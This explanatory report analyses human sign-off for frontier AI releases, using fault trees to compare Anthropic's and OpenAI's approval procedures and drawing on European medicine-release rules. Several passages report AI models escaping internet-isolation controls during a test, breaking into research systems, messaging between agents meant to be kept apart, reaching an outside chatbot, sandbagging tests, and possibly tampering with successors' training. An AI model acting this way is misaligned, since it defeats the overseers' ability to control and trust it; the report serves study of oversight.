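# Single points of failure in human sign-off for AI model releases

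## How a release is approved and how approval can fail

Human sign-off for an AI model release is the recorded approval by which a named person or body at an AI company allows a new model to be used more widely, such as by the company's own staff or by the public. The point where the model must wait for that approval is called a release gate. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, use release gates because a model can help people make weapons or break into computer networks, or can act against the wishes of those who run it. Withdrawing a model later does not undo what people have already done with it. Usually only a handful of people give this approval, and they can make mistakes, resign, come to depend on the people they check, lose an argument over whether to approve a model, or stop reading the warnings.

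### From finished training to public release

Take an invented model, Larch, whose developers have just finished training it. Its path follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written procedure for models that might cause severe harm, by which OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (OpenAI was rewriting the procedure by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but was still classifying its model Astra under it on 1 September.)

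Larch's testers begin with automated tests. For each test, the company has set in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a known biological weapon. The testers use a version of Larch that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the scores are inconclusive, the reviewers can ask for expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or outside assessments, all of which take longer.

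The results go into a written risk assessment. One part covers what Larch can do, and the other lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. A small group of reviewers reads the assessment and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. Suppose they find that a known trick gets Larch to answer requests it should refuse. The developers fix the problem and the testers start again, because the old assessment described a different model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that general risk-management standards also require reassessment after such a change.

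The reviewers then send their advice to the chief executive, who approves or rejects the release. The board of directors can ask for the papers and reverse the decision.

By this time Larch has probably passed other gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a model moving from research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to use inside the company, and only then to use outside it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, argued for an even earlier gate, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use their strongest models for AI research, with limited external oversight.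 A model that is dangerous to its own developers could therefore have been in use among them for weeks before it reaches the gate for public release.

### Four roles

Larch's approval process has four jobs that are easy to confuse, partly because a word like "oversight" can describe any of them. The testers produce evidence, the reviewers judge it, the chief executive decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse that decision. A group can do one of these jobs without having any part in the others. A lot of confusion about AI companies comes from hearing that a safety group "reviews" releases and assuming it can stop them.

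Companies also let the same people review the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. At Amazon, senior leadership does both, and the team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of company policies, gives Amazon a score of 10% for having designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk. The evidence can come from outside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that groups including METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing AI models, would examine its models and safeguards on site. Supplying evidence does not by itself give an assessor any say in what the company then decides.

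Timing matters most for the power to reverse an approval. OpenAI (2025) told governments that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. That power is much more useful before launch than after. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), reversing the approval may achieve almost nothing, because anyone may have a copy.

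### Single points of failure

For a release gate, a single point of failure is one person, team or piece of evidence whose failure alone lets an unsafe model through. Engineers look for such points by working backwards from the accident. They write the unwanted event at the top of a diagram, called a fault tree, and ask what would be enough to cause it, then what would be enough to cause that, and so on. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of failures that together cause the top event, so if any one is removed, the rest are not enough. *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, an entry in AIChE's chemical engineering glossary, expressly includes human failures in its definition, so the idea applies to committees with little adjustment.

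A system may have several of these combinations. The one with the fewest members is the smallest failing set. For a release, this is the smallest group of people whose error, absence or bias would together allow an unsafe model to be released. If the set has only one member, that member is a single point of failure.

Suppose Larch is unsafe, and two reviewers, A and B, control whether it is released. Let T mean that Larch is released anyway, and let A and B also stand for the event that each reviewer wrongly approves it. In the engineers' notation, a plus sign means "or" and a dot means "and".

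- If either may approve alone, T = A + B. One error is enough.
- If both must approve, T = A · B. It takes two.

The second rule looks much safer, and it is, as long as the two of them have sound evidence. But A and B are reading the same test report. If the report is wrong in a way that neither could notice, both approve, and each has done the job properly. Call that failure E:

T = E + A · B

The smallest failing set again has only one member, E. Adding a third reviewer changes the expression to E + A · B · C, which further protects against the reviewers all failing but does nothing about E. Vesely and colleagues give a plumbing example with the same structure, in which two pumps send water to a reactor through one valve, and the water stops if both pumps fail or the valve sticks shut.

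How much a lone item like E matters depends on how often it fails, and nobody has good figures for that at AI companies. In the handbook's example of a pressure tank that can burst if its pump runs too long, the failure of one relay accounted for 86% of the estimated chance of rupture and a failure of the tank itself for 14%. Three other routes to rupture, each requiring two failures, together accounted for less than 0.1%. Vesely and colleagues add that the most common mistake among students doing this exercise was to go straight to the pressure switch and miss the relay completely. People analysing a release gate could easily make a similar mistake, because the committee is visible and the test report is an attachment. A well-made report may even make things worse. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy, cannot rule out unknown risks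 and may create a false sense of safety.

Larch's actual path is weaker than E + A · B, because its reviewers only advise. The chief executive can approve against their advice, so even two correct reviewers cannot prevent a wrong decision, D, and the expression becomes T = E + D. If a board examines each release before launch and can stop it, the expression improves to T = E + D · R, where R is the board's failure to step in. Vesely and colleagues recommend designing systems so that the "and" sits as near the top of the tree as possible. For a release gate, that means requiring agreement at the final decision. Having two people check an early draft of the report does not help much if one person can make the final decision alone.

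### When a reviewer is away

Suppose both A and B must approve Larch, and B is on leave the week it is ready. The outcome depends on the default, which is the rule for a reviewer who is silent, absent or undecided.

If the release waits for B to come back, A's mistake is still not enough to let Larch out, because B would have to be wrong as well. If the release proceeds without B, perhaps because the company counts two days' silence as consent, A's mistake is enough, and the two-person gate has become a one-person gate even though nobody changed the rules. If A is away too, Larch is released without anyone having judged it.

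If a release has to wait for an absent reviewer, one person's illness can delay a safe model. OpenAI avoids this with its advisory group by letting leadership decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document aimed at new Californian and European laws, the company does not release a model it has found too risky unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. The two rules are compatible, but the second protects people only after somebody has found the model too risky, and the first allows the company to go ahead without hearing from the group best placed to make that finding.

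### How people fail at the gate

Fault trees suit relays, which either open or stick. People fail in less tidy ways, and four of them matter especially here.

Turnover is the most obvious way approval can fail. When reviewers leave, they take with them the memory of which past warnings were serious and which assurances proved empty. The default for an absent reviewer also applies, but with no return date. Some turnover is deliberate. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them for continuity.

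Capture occurs when a reviewer drifts towards the interests of those under review because of pay, career, dependence or loyalty. It can happen without a bribe and without the reviewer noticing. At OpenAI, the leadership that receives the group's advice also appoints its members and chair. This does not prove that any particular judgement was compromised, but people worry about this kind of arrangement. Outside assessors can be captured too. Ziosi and colleagues describe early "external" audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

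An overruled objection occurs when a reviewer correctly warns against a release and the decision-maker hears the warning but proceeds anyway. The usual proposed remedy is a veto, which lets its holder stop a release even if the final decision-maker wants to go ahead. An adviser whom the chief executive can overrule does not have a veto, even if the adviser is senior and rarely overruled.

Finally, alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to warnings when most of them turn out not to matter. Someone who has read forty alarming paragraphs that came to nothing will read the next one more quickly. This is hard to spot from outside because a signature doesn't show how carefully the approver read. Faster release schedules presumably make it worse. In 2025, OpenAI gave more frequent deployments as a reason for relying on automated tests. These tests save testers some work, but they still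 produce reports that a small group must read.

### Two kinds of error

An approval process can let through an unsafe model or block a safe one, and most rules that make one of these errors rarer make the other more common. Suppose two approvers each wrongly approve one unsafe model in ten and wrongly refuse one safe model in ten, and suppose their mistakes are unrelated (a large assumption). If approval from either one is enough, 19% of unsafe models get through (1 − 0.9²) and 1% of safe ones are blocked. If both must approve, 1% of unsafe models get through and 19% of safe ones are blocked. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each error does, and that harm falls on different people. A company loses sales as soon as a model is blocked, while much of the harm from an unsafe release may fall on people outside the company.

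Better evidence is the main way to reduce both errors at once. OpenAI says it aims for tests with high precision, so that most alarms are real, and high recall, so that most real dangers set off an alarm. When it cannot have both, it has at times risked a false alarm by treating a model as over a danger threshold because it could not rule that out. Such a finding calls for stronger safeguards but need not block the model. Evidence also improves with time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that a model the company had earlier thought might reach its highest level of concern for cyberattacks was found to meet it after more testing. An earlier decision would have rested on the weaker finding.

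Both errors are hard to count afterwards. If a model is blocked, no one finds out whether its release would have been harmless, and an unsafe model that is released may, by luck, do no damage for a long time. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a good decision, which turns out well, from a correct decision, which fits the information available at the time. In their example, shares may collapse in price even though everything known on the day of purchase favoured buying them. An uneventful release is therefore weak evidence that approving it was the correct decision.

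### Who should sign off

Proposals for making release approval more reliable fall into three broad groups. The first would give the decision to one named person, who could not share the blame with a committee and so would have a strong reason to read the file. The second would give several reviewers inside the company the power to stop a release, so that one person's mistake would not be enough to let a bad release through. The third would require approval from outside the company, because everyone inside works for the organisation that wants to launch.

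The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help answer. Do reviewers make different mistakes, or do they all make the same one because they rely on the same misleading test? Do their objections change what the company does? Do reviewers stay in their jobs and independent of the people they check? And can they keep up when models and warnings arrive faster than a small team can read?

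## Who has the final say at AI companies

At Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two people usually have the final say over a release. Others advise them, hear about the decision afterwards or can reverse it, but the written procedures seldom require anyone else's agreement before a launch. The procedures also leave basic matters open, such as what happens if an approver is away or two approvers disagree.

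### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has organised its approvals around Risk Reports. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models, plus any internal models that it thinks could pose much greater risks than earlier ones. The report describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets these rules. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

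At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release plans based on it may go ahead. After approving a report, they promptly send it, with their decision and the internal comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose the board.

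The board and the LTBT must also approve the report, bringing the number of approvers to four, if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that it should go ahead because other companies' models already create much of the danger, so its own model adds little. The extra check makes sense because every company can make the same argument at the same time, and if they all accept it, nobody holds back. But Anthropic doesn't define a "major role", and the RSO's duties include making judgement calls about the policy's meaning. An RSO who wanted to avoid a board vote could therefore decide that none was needed.

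Approvers also have to use more judgment than they used to. Anthropic previously committed to safeguards that would reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It also published lists of the controls required at each level of danger, so an approver could check a model against a list. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to assess how strong the argument for safety is. That may suit a fast-moving technology better, but it makes the result depend more on who assesses the argument. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. The company concluded that the model fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

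Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, and it doesn't name the person who would decide.

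### Releases between reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. A report may describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model the day after that date and publishes its next report six months after the current one, about seven months pass before the model appears in a report.

Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. However, the policy's approval steps apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the chief executive must approve this shorter analysis. The only approver it names for the release itself is the RSO, whose duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy doesn't define "relevant".

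In practice, the chief executive may well approve every major launch. The two approvers may also have agreed to the release months earlier, as one of the plans that followed from a previous Risk Report. But the most important test results may not exist until training is over, so agreeing to a planned release is not the same as approving the model itself.

Anthropic has some ways of catching a mistake later. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it, and they still get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks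 whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge the decisions, so a careless but correctly documented approval would pass.

### OpenAI's single decision-maker

Larch's release process comes from Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which calls the group that advises on releases the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Its chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make. This lets a divided group give clear advice, but a recommendation "from the SAG" may be the view of one person appointed by the company's leadership.

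"Leadership" in the framework is also one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to launch. OpenAI doesn't say how long a designation lasts or whether the public will learn of it. Nor does it rule out designating the executive responsible for launching the product. A designee can decide when the chief executive is absent, but outsiders may not know who approved a model.

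The SAG has some powers of its own. It approves the company's descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also settles disagreements about whether to tell the public about a safety incident, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's risk management. So the SAG can require that a model go through the process and that the company disclose an incident afterward, but it can't block the model's release.

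Many releases don't need a completely new review. The framework applies when a new or updated model could plausibly reach a danger threshold that an existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse previously tested safeguards, and smaller models derived from one that fell below its "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra measures. This saves reviewers a lot of repeated work, but if the old report is wrong, every release that relies on it has the same flaw. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several checks fail together.

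A similar problem can arise within a single review. If a model stays below the preset scores on automated tests, the SAG may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. If the tests miss the ability, the SAG therefore also loses its main reason to investigate further. OpenAI recognises that this could happen through sandbagging, its term for a model behaving differently in a test from how it would in real use. It plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities.

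OpenAI also treats arguments about competitors differently from Anthropic. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions don't require any additional approvers, whereas Anthropic involves its board and the LTBT when it makes the same argument.

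### OpenAI's rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that month, refers readers to Appendix B for details of how the company governs releases. It also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, oversight of risks there. OpenAI doesn't say whether that board could stop a European release.

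OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. This put pressure on OpenAI to rewrite its 2025 framework, which requires it to halt further development at that level until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be adequate. The company hadn't yet written that standard in 2025 and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Whoever approves the new standard has a large part in deciding whether work on such a model can continue.

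In its September document on safety cases, OpenAI calls for documentation before training but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. It offers initial guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and investigating incidents, and says it is still working on a framework to codify them.

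OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before use outside it. The review examines both the model and its safeguards, and weak evidence can lead OpenAI to stop training or withhold a release. According to 日本時事新聞, the SAG may check the decisions at each stage, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" is consistent with the 2025 rule that leadership can decide without the SAG, and it leaves open how often the group takes part.

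Three former OpenAI safety employees describe the company's oversight differently from its own frameworks. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter written just after the company dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni address three bodies as responsible for overseeing safety. Two are the SAG and the board committee, but the third, a Mission Advisory Council, has no role in either the *Preparedness Framework* or the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Some of the offices in those documents may also have changed. Under the May framework, the Head of Preparedness could propose changes to it, but OpenAI has since dissolved the Preparedness team and given its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

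### The procedures compared

The table lists Anthropic's approval of a Risk Report separately from a release between reports because the policy names different approvers for them. "No rule" means the company's published procedure doesn't settle the matter, though the company may have a private rule or an established custom.

| | Anthropic: Risk Report | Anthropic: release between reports | OpenAI: release under the *Preparedness Framework* |
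|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal specialists and reviewers, and usually outside experts | No rule, though the RSO must use the company's risk assessments | The SAG |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO, plus the board and LTBT if competitors' risks play a major role | RSO; no rule on the chief executive's part | Chief executive or a designee |
| Who can reverse the decision, and when | No rule; the board and LTBT hear promptly after approval | No rule | The board, "where necessary", with no time limit; its safety committee can delay a release |
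| Default | No rule if the chief executive or RSO is absent; if the board and LTBT must approve, their silence doesn't count | No rule | Leadership can proceed without the SAG, and its decision stands unless the board acts |
| Deputy | None named | None named | The chief executive may designate someone; no name given |

Anthropic's board has some power even without a rule on reversal, because a company's board normally has authority over its chief executive whether or not a safety policy mentions it. But the board would ordinarily have to undo a decision rather than withhold consent beforehand.

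Anthropic's policy addresses what happens if an approver doesn't respond in only one place. It requires "explicit approval" from the board and the LTBT, so the plan can't proceed if either fails to answer. The policy has no such rule for the RSO, whose job includes approving individual releases. If the RSO fell ill in the week of a launch, Anthropic could wait, appoint somebody else, or perhaps reasonably treat an earlier approval as enough, and any of these would be consistent with the policy.

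### How many people have to be wrong?

Fault-tree notation makes the two companies easier to compare. Let T stand for an unsafe model going ahead and E for misleading evidence that none of the approvers could see through. Four letters stand for a wrong approval at Anthropic: C by the chief executive, S by the RSO, B by the board and L by the LTBT. D stands for a wrong decision by OpenAI's chief executive or designee.

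- Anthropic, plans in a Risk Report: T = E + C · S
- Anthropic, when the argument rests heavily on competitors' risks: T = E + C · S · B · L
- Anthropic, a release between reports: T = E + S
- OpenAI, a release under the framework: T = E + D

Leaving E aside, at least two people would have to fail for Anthropic's sign-off on plans in a Risk Report to fail. For a release between reports, the policy, read literally, depends on one person, the RSO. OpenAI's sign-off also depends on one person. On paper, Anthropic's policy is therefore clearly stronger than OpenAI's when the company approves a Risk Report, but its advantage is much less clear on the day it releases a model.

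The figure of two is correct only if "the CEO and RSO" means that either can stop a plan by refusing. That is the natural reading, but Anthropic gives no procedure for a disagreement and doesn't say who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss one. If the CEO can do both, the CEO could eventually replace an RSO who keeps refusing with someone more willing to approve. The RSO's approval would still be a check, because replacing the RSO would take time and attract attention inside the company, but it would be a weaker check than approval from someone the CEO can't replace.

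At OpenAI, the count rises to two if the Safety and Security Committee examines each release before launch and uses its power to delay. The expression then becomes T = E + D · B, where B is now the committee's mistake. OpenAI told governments in 2025 that the committee oversees major releases. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the committee "visibility into processes" and allows it to review decisions, but doesn't require a review before each launch.

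E appears in all four expressions, as it did in Larch's. Anthropic found a mild example in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low, and its internal report had disclosed the gap, so the approvers could allow for it. They could not have allowed for a gap that the testers hadn't noticed.

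Changing the rules is another way past a release gate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and its advice goes through the same process as its advice on a release. One person at OpenAI can therefore decide both what the standard is and whether a model meets it, unless the board steps in. Anthropic's policy is better protected but not especially stable, since the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One version strengthened outside oversight by letting the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and giving it a say in who carries out the review.

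### Use inside the company

Even a perfect approval process for public releases would not have prevented the worst failure that OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026, because it came from a model that the company had no plans to release. During an internal cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that an unreleased research model did most of this. It used an internal service for fetching software to reach the internet and as a message board for AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

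OpenAI's procedures did cover some internal use before this. The 2025 framework applies to AI agents that only employees use, if they are substantially more advanced than earlier ones. A model at the "High" level for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still urged OpenAI to assess the dangers of internal use before staff widely adopt a model, rather than afterwards.

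The November document requires a model to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it before employees can use it outside its sealed research environment. OpenAI says this step changes the risk in a major way because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. The review before internal use may therefore matter as much as the one before public release, though it gets far less attention.

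In research, the risky decision is often whether to stop something already running. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It has also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That fixes the mechanical part of the delay, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

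Anthropic's written rules for internal use rely more on review after the fact. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, which may come after employees have started using the model. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The RSO's duty to approve "relevant" decisions may apply before internal use begins, but the policy doesn't specify when it does.

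This matters for public releases too. Anthropic warns that a model in heavy use at an AI company might have the opportunity to interfere with the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety. If that happened, a weak internal gate would produce a failure that approvers at a later gate can't see. In the notation above, a mistake about one model would become E for the next.

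### Ratings and other companies

Most published safety policies look more alike in the dangers they describe than in whom they put in charge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that policies set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards are inadequate. The three policies compared in one version of the report were vaguer about accountability, and expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. A promise to halt has little force unless someone has the duty to determine whether the conditions are met and the power to act if they are.

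The Future of Life Institute makes a similar criticism of Google DeepMind. It credits the company with extending its safety framework to cover internal use and models that act against their developers' wishes. But it asks the company to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. If a specialist rater still has to ask for clear authority, other outsiders probably cannot work out the company's smallest failing set. Amazon's low mark in 2025 for lacking people with a formal role in challenging management suggests a related weakness. These ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so a poor score may reflect a bad procedure or only a poor description of it.

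The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the SAG. On paper, this would change T = E + D to T = E + D · G, where G means that the SAG wrongly approves, and the smallest failing set would grow from one person to two. Two other rules would have to change for the improvement to be real. Leadership can currently decide without the SAG's participation, so it could avoid a refusal by not waiting for an answer. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair, who makes the group's final decisions, so the two people would be the chief executive and someone chosen by the chief executive or a designee.

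## The case for one named decision-maker

A company may deliberately make a release depend on one person, even though this looks like a defect on a fault tree. Someone who alone must answer for a decision has a strong reason to make it carefully, while people who share a decision can each blame the others. One person can also act quickly in an emergency.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. This is known as the problem of many hands. Thompson thought the usual answers, based on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had done and could have done differently.

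Suppose five reviewers vote four to one to release the model Larch, and it turns out to be dangerous. Each of the four can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without their vote, because the other three would still have been a majority. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this reasoning the excuse from alternative cause and rejects it. If the excuse clears one of the four, it clears all of them, and nobody is left to answer for the release. AI companies use a version of the same excuse when they say that a competitor would have released a similar model anyway.

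A sole signatory can't blame a vote for the decision. Pleading ignorance is also difficult, because under Thompson's standard an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong incentives to finish a job fast. Someone who expects to be judged by that standard has good reason to read the whole test report before signing and to ask what the testers left out.

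A lone reader would have to be much more careful to make up for the loss of a second reader. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person who knows nobody else will check finds a serious flaw in the file 90% of the time, while two people who each count on the other read less closely and each find it only 60% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, the pair finds it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so the lone reader does better. But if sharing the job lowers each person's rate only to 70%, the pair finds it 91% of the time. The two arrangements break even when each member of the pair finds the flaw about 68% of the time.

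The argument is also stronger against committees that vote than against groups in which each person holds a veto. If Larch needs every reviewer's approval, any one of them can stop it, so none can later say it would have passed anyway. They can still say they trusted a colleague to check the part they skipped.

Thompson's 2017 proposal is to name particular people or groups as overseers, not to appoint a single decision-maker. The overseers must watch for faults in how an organisation works and either correct them or recommend corrections. Thompson admits that this involves more people, though with more precisely defined responsibilities. One of the examples is the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, where the people on board did not know at the time who was in charge. Another shows that a named person also needs authority. After the attacks of 11 September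 2001, the United States created a National Intelligence Director to take personal responsibility for coordinating its agencies, but never gave the director the necessary power over budgets and staff.

### Speed and delay

In September 2026, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop a misbehaving training run. In that situation, a company wants someone on duty who can stop the model without calling a meeting. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company can ask its Safety Advisory Group to fast-track a report on an urgent risk while the group's chair works out an immediate response with leadership.

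Speed is mainly a reason to let one person stop a model, though. A release is seldom urgent, except when a new version fixes a dangerous fault in a model already in use. A company could let any one of several people stop a model and still require two of them to approve a release.

A company might also refuse, as OpenAI does, to let its advisers block a release by delaying their advice. If the decision must wait for that advice, advisers can stop a release by never finishing. In practice this gives them a veto that nobody has to sign, explain or defend afterwards. The problem of many hands then returns in a different form, because no one can be held responsible for blocking the model. An overworked group can do this without meaning to.

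A deadline would solve most of the problem. Reviewers might have ten days to give written advice. The chief executive could reject that advice and record why, or decide without it if it hadn't arrived by then. OpenAI's rule goes further than it needs to, since leadership can decide before the advisers have had a chance to comment.

### The Qualified Person

European medicine manufacturing has a well-developed system of release by a single signature. Before a company may sell a batch of medicine in the European Union, a Qualified Person (QP) must certify that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with the law, good manufacturing practice and the marketing authorisation, which is the official approval of the medicine. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), an uncertified batch stays at the factory or goes under quarantine to another approved site, with physical or electronic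 safeguards against early release, so the batch waits if the QP refuses to sign or is away.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets the qualifications for a Qualified Person (QP). QPs normally need a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, including organic chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. QPs also need at least two years' experience of analysing and testing medicines at authorised manufacturers, or less if their degree was longer. After that, the European Commission expects them to be able to prove that they have kept up their training in the products and processes they certify.

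QPs must personally ensure only three things: that the company's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. They are also responsible for 21 other matters, from audits of suppliers to the final test results, but trained staff or outside firms may do that work. The European Commission accepts that QPs will rely on the manufacturer's quality system, and asks them to have continuing assurance that their reliance is well founded. Where several factories contribute to a batch, a QP at each site can sign for that site's work, and one QP then certifies the finished product. Many people are therefore involved in releasing a batch of medicine too, but named people sign for the important steps.

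The QP's discretion is narrow. When something unexpected happens during production, the QP may certify the batch only if the medicine and its ingredients meet their registered specifications and a risk assessment shows a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. The QP has no authority to weigh a larger risk against the benefits of selling the batch.

A QP's personal liability for carelessness varies by country, because national law determines whether they risk a fine or prosecution. The European Parliament and Council require each member state to enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allow it to suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. A reform of the EU's medicines legislation takes effect on 23 December 2026, with most provisions applying from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*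 (2026), an announcement from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. A text of the new directive from the Council of the European Union (2026), which predates its final adoption, keeps the QP and extends a suspension to "all manufacturing authorisations concerned", so a suspended QP should be unable to keep signing under a different authorisation.

A manufacturer must have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. In practice it needs cover for holidays and illness, and the substitute must also be a QP, so a company can't hand the job to any available executive. The European Parliament and Council also require the company to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly, which makes it harder to remove a stubborn one quietly. However, a company with two QPs might take a doubtful batch to the more obliging one.

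The law doesn't require the QP to be independent of the manufacturer. A qualified owner may even act as the QP. Thompson argues that overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, but recognises that the two can conflict, since people learn most about an organisation by working inside it. The European rules favour knowledge, and rely on outside qualifications and the threat of suspension to counteract pressure from the employer.

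### The engineer's seal

A professional engineer's seal works in a similar way. In the United States and Canada, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the plans for a structure such as a bridge, taking responsibility for work they did or supervised. A state or provincial body grants the licence based on education, experience and examinations, and can revoke it. Much of the design must follow published codes. But most US states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so the seal is least common at manufacturers, which are the companies most like AI developers.

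### Would the same conditions hold at an AI company?

Both systems make a single signature tolerable in much the same way. Outsiders set the signatory's qualifications, and most of the criteria for approval exist before anyone signs. A careless signatory can lose the right to practise, and a substitute needs the same training.

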